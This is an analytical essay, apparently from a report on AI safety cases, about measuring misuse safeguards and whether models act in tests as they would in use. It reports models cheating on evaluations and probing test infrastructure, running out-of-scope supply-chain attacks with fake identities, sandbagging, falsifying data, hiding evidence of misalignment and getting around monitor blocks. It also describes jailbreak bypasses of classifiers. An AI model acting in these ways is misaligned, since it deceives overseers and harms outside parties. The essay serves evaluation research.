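The red-team measurement is useful only if the red team attacked the safeguards that users will face, or weaker ones. A developer can get this wrong even with a large red team, as Anthropic's tests in early 2025 show. Anthropic had built classifiers to block help with chemical, biological and similar weapons. Sharma and colleagues report that 183 active participants spent more than 3,000 hours over two months attacking a prototype without finding a universal bypass.

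But the prototype refused too many harmless requests and cost too much to run. In February 2025 Anthropic put a more practical version online for a week as a public demonstration, and 339 people spent about 3,700 hours trying to break it. Four got past all eight levels of the challenge, one with a universal bypass.

The participants, questions and safeguards all changed between the two tests, so nobody can tell how much each contributed to the different outcome. Although the prototype was unfinished, it was stricter than anything Anthropic could have sold. Cunningham, Persic and colleagues (2026) describe later classifiers in *Constitutional Classifiers++* and thank AISI, the US center and FAR.AI, a nonprofit that researches AI security, for red-teaming "various versions" of the system. Each of those tests is direct evidence only about the version that the testers attacked.

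OpenAI had a similar problem with GPT-5.5 in April 2026. According to OpenAI's system card, AISI developed a universal bypass in six hours of expert work. The bypass worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied, even when the model acted as an agent over many steps. OpenAI then made several changes to the safeguards, but the version it gave AISI had a configuration fault, so AISI could not verify that the final safeguards worked.

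OpenAI had also hired outside testers, and it reports that the final version blocked every serious cyber bypass they had found and verified. This is evidence that the repairs worked against known attacks, but it doesn't measure how long an expert would need to find a new one. In *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026), Transformer's Shakeel Hashim objected that the public had only OpenAI's word that the model was safe to release, though he allowed that the new safeguards might be robust. Someone filling in the uplift model that week would have had to guess E(r) for the safeguards in use, because it had been measured only before the repairs.

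AISI and OpenAI went through several rounds of attack and repair on GPT-5.6, released in July 2026. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that AISI found universal bypasses for cyber requests in every round, often within hours. OpenAI worked to reproduce and block each one, but AISI expected further testing to find similar ones. This is stronger evidence than OpenAI had for GPT-5.5, because AISI attacked again after the repairs, but it is not reassuring. Although the repairs may have stopped particular methods, AISI could still find others in a working day or so.

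The GPT-5.6 testers could also see things that an ordinary attacker can't, including the reasoning of the AI monitor that checks answers and the classifiers' verdicts as they worked. An equally skilled outsider would therefore probably need more hours than they did. A safety case that relies on the testers' hours would then err toward overstating the risk, which is safer than understating it.

OpenAI also searched for universal bypasses automatically, using computing power equivalent to more than 700,000 hours on an A100 graphics chip. With blocking switched off, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 83.0% of a set of cybersecurity tasks while under the best attack from this search, compared with 83.6% normally. The bypass therefore barely reduced the model's skill, which supports treating a bypassed assistant as an unrestricted one. With the safeguards on, the attack succeeded on 10.0% of tasks at first and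 on none after OpenAI made further changes, though that result applies only to this attack.

As models improve, an hour spent bypassing safeguards also gives an attacker access to more capability. With its safeguards switched off by AISI, GPT-6.2 Astra took over the institute's Zero Energy network, which had taken five months to design, build and secure, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). If the next model can do twice as much damage, safeguards that take just as long to bypass will leave more risk than before.

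### What a failed search costs

Anthropic reported a better result for Claude Fable 5, which it released in June 2026. In the weeks before launch, government testers, private organisations and Anthropic's own staff together spent thousands of hours attacking the safeguards. None had found a universal bypass by the time of Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*. Anthropic expected someone to find one eventually, and said it had aimed to make that very expensive.

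In July, FAR.AI estimated the cost of finding a universal attack, which it defined as one that succeeds on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in one subject. It collected more than 60 publicly documented techniques and ran 1,000 random combinations of them and 500 chosen with expert guidance against each of four models. *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026) reports that finding a universal attack cost about $58 on xAI's Grok 4.5 and about $278 on Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) gives a cost of $24 for Grok's weakest subject. The search found no universal attack on Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, so FAR.AI put the cost for those models above $14,200.

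Yet AISI had found universal bypasses on GPT-5.6 within hours. If an expert charged $300 an hour and needed ten hours, a bypass would cost $3,000, about a fifth of FAR.AI's $14,200 minimum. Both results can be right, because FAR.AI tried basic, known techniques on the released product, while AISI's experts had privileged access and could develop new ones. The $14,200 is therefore a minimum only for FAR.AI's kind of search, and a better attacker might pay much less. FAR.AI describes its standard as deliberately modest and does not claim that a model meeting it is secure.

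The two testers' results are hard to compare anyway. *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, a report from the research centre GovAI, finds no agreed way to judge whether safeguards against biological misuse work or to compare them across models.

FAR.AI's price gap also shows an awkward feature of the uplift model. An attacker refused by one assistant can move to another. If a rival's assistant is just as helpful and costs $58 to bypass, the attacker's chance of success is already high before the careful developer releases anything, so the developer's product adds little to the risk. The developer could therefore stay within its risk limit because a competitor was careless. That result would correctly describe the risk added by the one product, but the public is exposed to the total risk.

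### Many attackers, one bypass

Paid testers may try less hard than people with a cause, or think of different things. Clymer and colleagues propose that the developer hire people with a record of getting past safeguards, pay them bonuses for success, and make sure they own no shares in the company. The testers would have at least the resources and information available to a novice. This makes it reasonable to assume that one tester is more capable than one novice.

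But many more people use a popular assistant than test it. Suppose each person who tries has a 1% chance of finding a universal bypass within a month. A red team of 20 would find one about 18% of the time, while a crowd of 1,000 almost certainly would. If the finder publishes it, everyone else needs minutes instead of months. Their attempts are then no longer independent, as the uplift model assumes they are.

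In the example safety case, the developer responds by keeping the red team working after release. The team searches the internet for new ways to bypass the safeguards, and the developer pays rewards for reported bypasses. It also buys bypasses on black markets if the price falls to what a novice might pay. If the estimated risk approaches the limit, the developer has a month to repair the safeguards or restrict access.

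To check whether a month is quick enough, Clymer and colleagues simulated the worst case, in which a universal bypass suddenly lets everyone get past the safeguards. In their example, the risk took three months to pass the limit, because attackers still had a lot of work to do after gaining the AI's full help. That figure depends on their inputs, but the reasoning is sound for harms that take a novice months to prepare. It doesn't apply to fast attacks, which Clymer and colleagues leave as an open problem. In its fastest run, GPT-6.2 Astra took over Zero Energy in just over five hours, and a month would be too slow to stop a similar attack on a real network.

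### Repairs, bans and layers

Anthropic rapidly repaired Fable 5's safeguards after Amazon researchers found a way past them. Three days after the model's launch, the US government imposed export controls on it over this finding. Anthropic suspended access for everyone because it couldn't reliably check users' nationality. By the end of June it had trained a new classifier that, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), blocks the technique in over 99% of cases. The classifier also flags more harmless requests during ordinary programming.

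Less than three weeks is within the month that the example safety case allows, though the model was offline for most of that time. Anthropic also argues that the bypass was minor. It had led Fable 5 to find some software flaws and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Every other model that Anthropic tested, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same code. If Anthropic is right, the bypass gave attackers almost no uplift, however little effort it took.

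The number of hours alone would not show how severe a bypass is. Anthropic proposed rating a bypass by how far it takes the user beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work is needed to turn it into an attack, and how easily others could obtain it. In November 2026, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Google DeepMind, released a first framework for rating the severity of bypasses, according to Business Standard's *Explained*.

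A developer can fix a bypass only if it knows about it. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) write in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* that companies can usually fix a bypass once they learn of it, but that researchers lack a safe and reliable way to tell them. Anthropic opened a reporting programme for Fable 5 when it restored access. Criminals who find a bypass have no reason to report it, so the developer has to find out about it in other ways.

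OpenAI argues that serious help with a cyber attack takes dozens to hundreds of exchanges, which gives its monitors many chances to catch the user. On a deliberately difficult set of examples, the GPT-5.6 monitors caught 80.6% of the high-risk cyber cases. If misses were independent, someone who made five such requests would escape notice about once in 3,600 tries, and account bans would stop most attackers early.

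A universal bypass makes the monitor's misses dependent, because a method that gets one request past it will probably get the next one past. The same problem affects Anthropic's and OpenAI's argument that several imperfect layers together make misuse very difficult. The layers multiply the attacker's work if each requires a different method, but add little if one method defeats them all. OpenAI trains GPT-5.6's refusals of biological requests separately from its classifiers so that the two are less likely to fail together. But AISI's bypasses got through the combined real-time defences for cyber requests.

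Slower layers may still catch what the fast ones miss. Anthropic keeps Fable 5 customers' data for 30 days to investigate bypasses, and OpenAI looks for suspicious patterns across conversations. To measure this protection, a red team would have to behave like an attacker for weeks, using accounts that the company's investigators didn't know belonged to testers, and record how far it got before someone stopped it.

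## Whether the model acts in the test as it would in use

A red team can hide a test from a company's investigators by using ordinary accounts, but the model may still detect it. The model may then act differently than it would in use, even if the team tests the real model with its real tools and permissions.

A model can act differently in a test than in use for three reasons. Weak elicitation leaves some of the model's ability unused, so the model looks less capable than it is. Cheating, in which a model reaches the goal by a forbidden route, usually makes it look better at the task than it is. Evaluation awareness can make a model behave better than usual if it thinks somebody is watching, or worse if it thinks nothing around it is real.

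### Getting the most out of a model

Evaluators who want to see the most a model can do ask its developer for more access than an ordinary account gives. For its June 2026 test of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR received the finished model and a "railfree" version without the usual guardrails. It also received the model's raw reasoning and a guide to setting up the Codex harness, the software through which OpenAI's models use tools and work on long coding tasks.

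Testers need a version without refusals because a refusal lowers the score just as a failure does. If a model can solve 60% of a set of hacking tasks but refuses half of them, it will score about 30%. The effect could be much larger for a model like GPT-6 Astra, which refuses most forbidden cyber requests, so a test of dangerous skills on the released product might measure little except refusals.

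A low limit on tokens, the pieces of text that a model reads and writes, also lowers the score. AISI and the security company Irregular found that evaluators need to allow recent models a large number of tokens to understand their cyber abilities. AISI later found that raising the limit also changed how difficult the solved tasks were and how fast the best models seemed to be improving.

The results from Zero Energy, AISI's well-protected simulated network, give an idea of the size of this effect. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run used 73.1 million tokens, according to Help Net Security. If AISI had stopped every run at that point, the model would have succeeded about six times in twelve instead of every time. And because even the fastest run took more than five hours, a five-hour limit would have produced no successes in the 23 completed runs by the two Astra models. By the rule of three, a developer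 could then have claimed with 95% confidence that the success rate was below 13%. That claim would have been true of five-hour attacks and badly wrong about longer ones. (The models might have worked faster if they had known about a limit.)

Raw reasoning helps testers see why a model failed, though it does not raise the score. The model may have lacked the skill, run into a fault in the test software, or held back on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. An inability argument fails if the model was sandbagging. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra, when told to underperform, seemed able to do so without alerting monitors designed to catch it. OpenAI does not claim that Astra sandbags without instructions, but the result makes a low score with innocent-looking reasoning weaker evidence of inability than it used to be. Training the model to succeed at the task,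 as Clymer and colleagues require for an inability argument, is a stronger check, but it takes more time and access than outside testers usually get.

### Reaching the goal by a forbidden route

In AISI's cyber tests, a model has to find a "flag", a string of characters hidden in a simulated system, and rules limit what it may attack. AISI counts a model as cheating if it breaks those rules or takes a shortcut outside the task's scope, whether or not it meant to deceive anyone. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from July 2026, reports that all five models in the study tried to cheat, although nobody had prompted them to.

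The cheating rates appear in The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. GPT-5.4 cheated most often, in 67 of 475 runs (14.1%), followed by GPT-5.6 Sol (12.6%), GPT-5.5 (11.4%), Claude Opus 4.7 (9.1%) and Claude Mythos Preview (7.8%). The more capable models did not cheat more often. AISI infers that how a developer trains a model substantially affects how often it cheats.

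Some models searched the internet for solutions. Others attacked systems that were not the target, including the one they were running on, or probed the test software for the answer. In the most extreme case, AISI had misconfigured a task, making it impossible to solve. The model tried to get into AISI's test infrastructure by writing and running code on an outside service, which set off a security alert. The attempt did no damage, but AISI says it could have worked against a less secure system.

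Testers can't reliably catch cheating by asking the model about it. The models described their actions as wrong less than half the time. Reading their reasoning helps more with some models than with others. According to The Decoder, GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning showed no sign of the forbidden action in 40% of its known cheating cases, and Claude Opus 4.7 wrote no reasoning about the action in 87% of its own.

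AISI also uses an AI monitor and has people review the transcripts by hand. To the best of its knowledge, none of the model successes in its published results came from cheating. This claim covers only cheating that the reviewers could recognise.

If testers miss a cheat, they overestimate the model's skill at the task. This error is on the safe side for an inability argument, since it makes the model look more dangerous. But if they catch the cheat and mark the run as a failure, they may underestimate the model, because it might have solved the task honestly had there been no shortcut. For a deployment plan, the cheating can also matter more than the score. It shows what the model may do when it gets stuck on a task and finds a way around the rules, and there will be such ways on a company's own servers too.

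### One model, three time horizons

Cheating had a much larger effect on METR's attempt to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. The time horizon is not how long the model can keep running, as eWEEK's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) points out. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, METR gives a model more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day, records how consistently the model finishes each one, and calculates the task length at which it would succeed half the time.

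METR detected more cheating by Sol than by any other public model it had tested with its usual software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that set out the expected answer. METR calculated the time horizon three times, treating the cheating differently each time.

| Treatment of runs with cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
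| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | More than 270 hours | Beyond the range METR considers reliable |

The way testers count cheating can greatly change a model's estimated time horizon, which is the task length at which its success rate falls to 50%. Suppose a model tries ten tasks that would each take a person a day. It solves three honestly, cheats on five and fails two. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 60% if the testers leave those runs out, and 80% if cheating counts as success. Its time horizon is therefore less than a day in the first case and more than a day in the other two. How much more is hard to say, because the set contains hardly any longer tasks. The testers have to extend the trend far beyond the data, so a set of tasks lasting up to a day can produce an estimate of nearly seven working weeks.

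Excluding the cheating, which may seem the fairest treatment, left METR with no data for several of its most informative long tasks. The top of the resulting interval was 11,400 hours, more than five years of full-time work. A developer making an inability argument needs an upper limit on what its model can do, and this one is too high to be useful.

METR did not consider any of the three numbers a robust measurement. It judged that Sol was not far ahead of other leading models and could not fully automate AI research. It based this judgement on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared. The judgement was reasonable, but METR's own test of the real model contributed little to it.

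### Supply-chain attacks in a simulation

METR thinks the wording of a task can affect how often a model cheats. AISI measured such an effect when it tested GPT-6 Astra before the model's release in September 2026. The test covered supply-chain attacks, in which an attacker tampers with software that other people will install. AISI based it on recent cases in which models had attacked real open-source projects this way.

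AISI told the model that it was taking a difficult cybersecurity test. Internet access appeared to have been switched on by accident, and earlier attempts at the task had failed. Punto Informatico's *GPT-6 Astra può eseguire attacchi supply chain* adds that the model received a summary of those failures. There was no real internet or network. Whenever Astra used a tool, such as a command line, another language model made up the response. This let AISI watch a complete attack without risk to anyone, but any inconsistency in the invented responses could reveal to Astra that the environment was simulated.

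AISI also switched off the classifiers that normally block this kind of activity. With them on, a run without an attack could have meant either that the model had not attempted one or that a classifier had stopped it. The results therefore reflect Astra's own behaviour, and a company would need a separate test to learn how many attacks the safeguards would stop.

Astra completed a supply-chain attack in 29.2% of its runs, GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3%, and GPT-5.5 never did, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to*. Astra used fake identities to deceive the simulated developers of software outside the test's scope. When AISI rewrote the instructions to say that only the listed, local systems were in scope, Astra still occasionally completed an attack.

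In OpenAI's account of AISI's findings, published 25 days before AISI's own, clearer instructions cut the rate of the behaviour by a factor of 30. Astra showed the behaviour in 60 of 499 runs (12%) when the instructions did not mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 (0.4%) when they ruled it out more explicitly. The 12% and the 29.2% may come from different versions of the test or count different things, so they should not be treated as interchangeable.

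The lower rate is good news for a company that writes clear instructions, but it is uncertain. With two cases in 500 runs, the true rate could plausibly be from 0.05% to 1.4%. At those rates, a company that gave the model 10,000 tasks like this one in a year could expect between 5 and 140 attempted attacks. Confusion about the rules can't fully explain Astra's behaviour. In a subset of runs chosen because they were more likely to produce such attacks, the model considered the scope of the test every time and often went beyond it anyway.

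Astra also tried to ask the user for permission in 81% of cases, which GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5 never did. It got an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement, and sometimes took this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. The reply stood in for the company's staff, so the test overstates the danger if a person would have answered "no", but it may be quite accurate if the company plans to let its agents work unattended at night.

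Astra looked much safer than GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own tests, although it completed forbidden attacks more than four times as often as Sol in AISI's simulation. OpenAI took some of the hardest problems from ExploitGym, the cybersecurity benchmark, and put a second copy of the answer in a nearby system that the model had no permission to attack. At the highest reasoning setting, Sol mounted a substantial attack on the forbidden system in 55.4% of runs, and Astra did so in none.

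Both results could be correct, because a model could be willing to deceive outside developers but not to break into a planted server, or the reverse. OpenAI also trains its models against cheating and unauthorised actions, although it says it did not build training exercises to match this test. OpenAI warns that the clean result is limited evidence about other tasks, and AISI's simulation shows that the warning was justified. A company that had seen the results of only one of these tests could easily have chosen the wrong model for a given job.

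### If the model thinks nothing is real

AISI named simulation awareness, a model's recognition that its surroundings are simulated, as the main limitation of its results. Astra often considered in its reasoning that it might be in a simulation, and sometimes correctly pointed out inaccuracies in the simulation. AISI could not tell how much this had influenced the model's behavior.

Consider two hypothetical models that both complete an attack in 29.2% of simulated runs. The first behaves the same whether or not it classifies its surroundings as real, so it would attack just as often in real use. The second attacks only when it classifies its surroundings as simulated, which it does in 60% of the simulated runs, and it attacks in about half of those. The test result is equally likely with either model, so its Bayes factor between them is 1. The result is strong evidence against a third possibility,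 a model that would never attack, but testers need another kind of evidence to distinguish the first two.

The second model may still be unsafe. If it mistakes a real network for a simulated one in a tenth of its tasks, it will attack in about 5% of its tasks. Its safety then depends on how well it recognises reality, which is an odd thing for a safety case to rely on. In earlier incidents, models from other developers wrongly stated that parts of their real surroundings were simulated, then went beyond their permitted scope. AISI therefore thinks it possible that Astra would attempt such attacks outside a simulation. Agents in one of AISI's tests had already acted against real people and organisations on the live internet.

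A model's belief that nothing in a test is real can therefore make a bad result look worse than it should. A good result can also mislead if the model behaved well because it suspected a test. Apollo Research faced this problem when it tested a near-final version of Astra for deception and sabotage. In a simulated research task, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs (0.17%), compared with 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol. But across its tests, Apollo found that Astra's reasoning often mentioned being evaluated, and Apollo had only three days for the work. It concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment in either direction.

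Testers could correct for runs in which the model mentions a test by leaving them out. Suppose Astra had mentioned a test in half of the 10,000 runs and falsified nothing in those. All 17 falsifications would then come from the other 5,000 runs, and the rate would rise from 0.17% to 0.34%, which is still far better than Sol's. Apollo's caution makes more sense if some of the remaining runs were also affected, which is possible because a model may suspect a test without writing it down.

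### How often models mention a test

In 2025, Apollo Research and OpenAI reported a rise from 2% to 20.6% in how often a model's reasoning showed that it thought it was being tested. In Apollo's 2026 tests, the rate was 41.1% for Astra at its second-highest reasoning setting and 27.7% for GPT-5.5 at the same setting. The tests and models changed between the two years, so these figures don't form a trend line, but they leave little doubt that the problem has grown.

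At Astra's highest reasoning setting, the rate was 50.6%. Evaluators let a model reason for longer to see the most it can do, but the longer it reasons, the more often it seems to notice that it is in a test. It also writes more, so it has more opportunities to mention a suspicion it would have had anyway. A developer may therefore want to measure ability at the highest setting but behaviour at the setting its users will have.

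How often a model's reasoning mentions a test also depends on the test. When OpenAI had Astra continue conversations from real work, its reasoning mentioned a test in 9.6% of cases, far less often than in Apollo's artificial scenarios.

Removing the word "test" from the instructions is evidently not enough to make a test environment anonymous, because a model can work out a lot from small clues. In April 2026, AISI described putting an open-source agent called OpenClaw in a sandbox, a closed-off computing environment, on its research platform. AISI had taken initial precautions to hide where the agent was, but the agent still identified the institute by name, inferred who one of its human operators was, and reconstructed a timeline of some of the institute's research.

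### What testers do about awareness

The obvious remedy is to make tests more realistic. Researchers have built coding tests that models could not reliably distinguish from real sessions when asked to do so. This approach is useful for ordinary work such as coding, where testers have plenty of real sessions to imitate, but it is much harder to apply to the situations that matter most for catastrophe. Real users rarely leave an agent alone with a chance to take over a company's servers, so such a chance is good evidence of a test, however well the testers have copied the surroundings.

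Another approach is to start from situations in which models have already misbehaved, as AISI did for its supply-chain test. Anthropic also tried to reproduce misbehaviour in simulations, after Claude models broke into real organisations' systems during its evaluations. Claude Mythos 5, one of the models involved, did unusually badly on tests for the kinds of behaviour seen in the incidents, such as recklessness and biased reasoning. This is some evidence that artificial tests can identify a model that misbehaves for real. But Anthropic knew what to look for by then, which made the task much easier than predicting the incidents beforehand. AISI says that finding failures no earlier model has shown remains an urgent open problem.

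Testers can also compare runs in which the model mentioned being tested with runs in which it didn't. If the model behaves equally well in both, awareness of the test is less likely to explain its good behaviour. The comparison can still mislead, because the two groups of runs may differ in other ways. A model preparing a complicated attack has to examine its surroundings closely, so it is more likely to find a flaw in the simulation. The model would then voice suspicion more often in runs with attacks, even if the suspicion had no effect on its decision to attack.

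A direct experiment avoids that problem. Testers can stop a run just after the model writes that it is probably in a test, delete the remark, and let the model continue. They can also insert such a remark where the model made none. If attacks become more or less common, the remark must have had an effect. But deleting the remark leaves the clues that prompted it, so the model may reach the same conclusion again.

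OpenAI has another model read Astra's reasoning and flag cases in which good behaviour seems to follow from thoughts about oversight. It calls this "oversight gaming" and treats tests with a lot of such reasoning much like tests Astra saw during training. OpenAI acknowledges that the flags can't prove what caused the behaviour, because they rest on an interpretation of Astra's written reasoning.

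All methods that depend on written reasoning are also becoming less useful. OpenAI found that Astra was less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to include incriminating information in its reasoning and better at controlling what it wrote there. In one test, the model wrote disproportionately less when told that a monitor was reading its reasoning. Astra can also do much more without written reasoning than earlier models could. If a later model mentions tests less often, testers may not know whether it suspects them less often or just writes down less of its reasoning.

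METR had anticipated a version of this problem when it tested Sol. It saw Sol cheat and conceal misbehaviour fairly openly, which somewhat reassured METR because it suggested that OpenAI would also notice more dangerous tendencies. METR wrote that it could become more worried about catastrophic misalignment if later models misbehaved much less, since they might have learned to avoid detection. OpenAI had reported incidents to METR in which the model tried to get another copy of itself to hide evidence of misalignment.

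METR's argument is awkward for developers, because bad behaviour counts against a model but good behaviour may not count in its favour. The argument fits the results for Astra, which was released about two months after Sol. Astra behaved better in most of OpenAI's tests and was harder to monitor. Either better training or better hiding of bad behaviour would explain the improvement. OpenAI's strongest evidence for better training comes from tests that it wrote after it had finished training Astra. In one test, after a monitor blocked an action, Sol tried to get around the block in 5% of runs at its highest reasoning setting, while Astra never did. This makes it unlikely that Astra had merely learned the right answers to familiar tests, but a model that could recognise new tests as tests would also have passed.

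METR thinks no traditional test before release can establish whether a model acts in the test as it would in use, because evaluators would need deep access to the developer's internal systems. Apollo's four-month assignment at OpenAI should give outsiders some of that access. The work includes checking whether training rewarded subversion.

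## How much more realistic conditions tell: OpenAI's measured comparison

For ordinary misbehaviour, a developer can check whether a test matched real use by recording how often it expects a new model to misbehave, then releasing the model and counting how often it does. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues reported such a comparison in June 2026 in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. Because they work at OpenAI, they could use ChatGPT users' conversations, which outside testers don't have.

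OpenAI tested the same new models on a random sample of ordinary conversations and on conversations it had picked because they had made earlier models misbehave. The study therefore measures what a developer gains by giving the real model typical work instead of hard cases. Most of it does not measure the effect of replacing a real network with a mock-up, or a new model with an old one.

### Replaying old conversations

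Williams and colleagues call their method deployment simulation. It has five steps:

1. Take a random sample of user messages from recent conversations with the current model, along with everything that came before each message.
2. Let the new model write the next reply.
3. Have an AI system search these replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet.
4. Fix the instructions for a grader, another AI model, and count how often each kind of misbehaviour occurs. This rate is the forecast.
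5. After release, apply the same grader to real conversations with the new model, and compare.

For example, suppose someone asked the current model for tomorrow's train times, and it looked them up and answered. The simulation removes that answer and has the new model respond to the same request. If the new model makes up a timetable and claims to have found it online, the grader counts this as lying about tools.

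The study used about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, covering GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. About 700,000 came from GPT-5.4. All were from users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models, and OpenAI removed identifying information first. The researchers left out business customers, coding agents and any conversation with an attached file, so the results describe ordinary chat.

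OpenAI forecast the rates of 20 kinds of misbehaviour for GPT-5.4. Eleven were forbidden or harmful content, such as hate or help with violent crime. The other nine were mostly forms of deception, such as the model claiming to have finished a task when it had not.

OpenAI compared the simulation with two simpler methods. The first was its existing set of deliberately difficult prompts, which covered nine of the content categories. The second was to assume that each rate would stay the same as for the previous model, which requires no testing.

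### What the forecasts got right and wrong

The simulation was good at predicting whether a type of misbehaviour would become more or less common. In 13 cases, the real rate of a content category changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next. The simulation got the direction right in 12 of them, while the difficult prompts got it right in 7. However, for all but the four cases from GPT-5.4, the researchers made the forecasts after the real rates existed.

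Across 60 forecasts for three releases, the forecast and real rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, where 1 would be a perfect straight line. The correlation is high partly because some kinds of misbehaviour are always much more common than others. For GPT-5.4 alone, the rates that Williams and colleagues published give a correlation of about 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for reusing GPT-5.2's rates as the forecast. The median error for both methods is about a factor of 1.5.

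The formal test likewise found no overall gain over the old rates. The researchers scored each forecast by how probable it made the real outcome. If the grader finds *K* cases in *N* replies, a forecast rate *p* gets the score

−[K log p + (N − K) log(1 − p)] / N

and a lower score is better. The simulation scored better in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average was slightly worse. The test gave p = 0.66, so if the two methods were equally good, a result at least this favourable to the simulation would turn up about two times in three.

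Three categories account for most of this result, because errors on common kinds of misbehaviour can subtract many points. The table shows these three and two others, in cases per 100,000 replies.

| Misbehaviour | Real rate for GPT-5.4 | Simulation | Old rate (GPT-5.2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 206.8 | 198.2 | 65.0 |
| Fabricated facts | 322.3 | 127.2 | 267.7 |
| Calculator hacking | 35.2 | 1.7 | 11.0 |
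| Concealed uncertainty | 246.8 | 339.0 | 244.0 |
| Hate | 39.0 | 25.1 | 17.9 |

Lying about tools became three times as common, and the simulation forecast this almost exactly. But it lost about as many points on fabricated facts as it gained on lying about tools, and a further loss on calculator hacking left it behind overall.

Calculator hacking means that a model uses its web browser to do sums while acting as if it had run a search. It first appeared in GPT-5.1, and the researchers found that their search for unlisted misbehaviour would have caught it before release. This success is a single case, because calculator hacking was the only significant new kind of misbehaviour they knew of in ChatGPT over the period. But the worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was also for calculator hacking. It was 21 times too low, whereas no old rate was wrong by more than a factor of about six.

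The simulation was more accurate than the old rate in 8 of the 11 categories where rates had changed a lot, but in only 3 of the other 9. The first comparison favours the simulation, because choosing categories where the rate changed a lot also means choosing those where the old rate was wrong.

The researchers registered their first forecasts on 6 March 2026, before GPT-5.4's release. They then made the simulation more realistic and registered new forecasts on 20 April, after the release but a day before anyone on the team looked at the results. The March forecasts did not clearly beat either rival method. The April forecasts clearly beat the forecasts based on difficult prompts (p = 0.006), but the researchers then found a mistake in how they had calculated the rival forecasts, and correcting it weakened the result to p = 0.047. They say the corrected result should not count as confirmation,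 because they made the correction after seeing the outcomes. To their credit, they published all three versions.

### What a forecast is worth

The share of correct forecasts can be turned into a Bayes factor. Suppose a method is right with probability *a*, whether the rate will rise or fall. It is then *a*/(1 − *a*) times as likely to forecast a rise when the rate will rise as when it will fall. This factor is 12 for the simulation, which got 12 of 13 forecasts right, and 7/6, or about 1.2, for the difficult prompts, which got 7 of 13 right.

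A developer who thought a large rise and a large fall equally likely would become 92% confident of a rise if the simulation forecast one, but only 54% confident if the difficult prompts did. If forecasts were independent, about 16 from the difficult prompts would provide as much evidence as one from the simulation.

These factors are very uncertain because there are so few cases. The table gives 95% confidence intervals and adds the results for all 27 cases where the two methods can be compared, including those in which the rate hardly changed.

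| | Simulation right | Bayes factor | Difficult prompts right | Bayes factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rate changed by a factor of 1.5 or more | 12 of 13 | 12 (1.8 to about 500) | 7 of 13 | 1.2 (0.3 to 4.2) |
| All cases | 20 of 27 | 2.9 (1.2 to 8.0) | 16 of 27 | 1.5 (0.6 to 3.5) |

For the difficult prompts, the data don't rule out a factor below 1, which would mean that the forecasts tend to point the wrong way. The true uncertainty is larger still, because the 13 cases come from only seven categories, with extremism and hate appearing three times each.

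The second row better reflects a forecast's value when a developer makes it, because nobody knows in advance which rates will change a lot. By those figures, one forecast from the simulation is worth about three from the difficult prompts, rather than 16.

The calculation also assumes that each method forecasts rises as accurately as falls. The simulation predicted seven of the eight large rises and all five large falls. This fits the assumption, but thirteen cases are far too few to test it.

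The comparison is also a little unfair to the difficult prompts. Three of their six misses were for extremism, where no model gave a bad answer, so the prompts produced a tie instead of a forecast. Without those three cases, the scores are 9 out of 10 for the simulation and 7 out of 10 for the prompts, with factors of 9 and 2.3. Still, the ties reflect a real weakness, because a developer can't use a test on which every model gets a perfect score to forecast whether bad answers will become more or less common. The simulation's forecasts for extremism were also fragile. For GPT-5.4, the simulated rate rose from 0.8 to 1.3 per 100,000, a difference of one reply in a sample of 200,000.

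So typical conversations were probably better evidence on this question than hard ones, but the advantage could be anywhere from slight to enormous.

### Where the errors came from

A forecast can fail because people talk to the new model about different things than they did to the old one, or because the simulation doesn't reproduce the software around the model, such as its search tool. To separate these causes, the researchers also replayed GPT-5.4 in its own conversations after release. Any difference between that replay and the real rates had to come from the copied environment (or from chance), since the model and the conversations were the same. Comparing that replay with the replay of GPT-5.4 in GPT-5.2's conversations showed the effect of the change in conversations.

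The copied environment caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect copy, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. The researchers suspect the main fault was that they had generated the replies with different software from what serves ChatGPT's users. They say they have since corrected this.

This matters for anyone who builds a mock-up, because the researchers' test used the real model and real requests and still missed a common behaviour almost entirely. The cause was probably a software difference that nobody would have called important beforehand.

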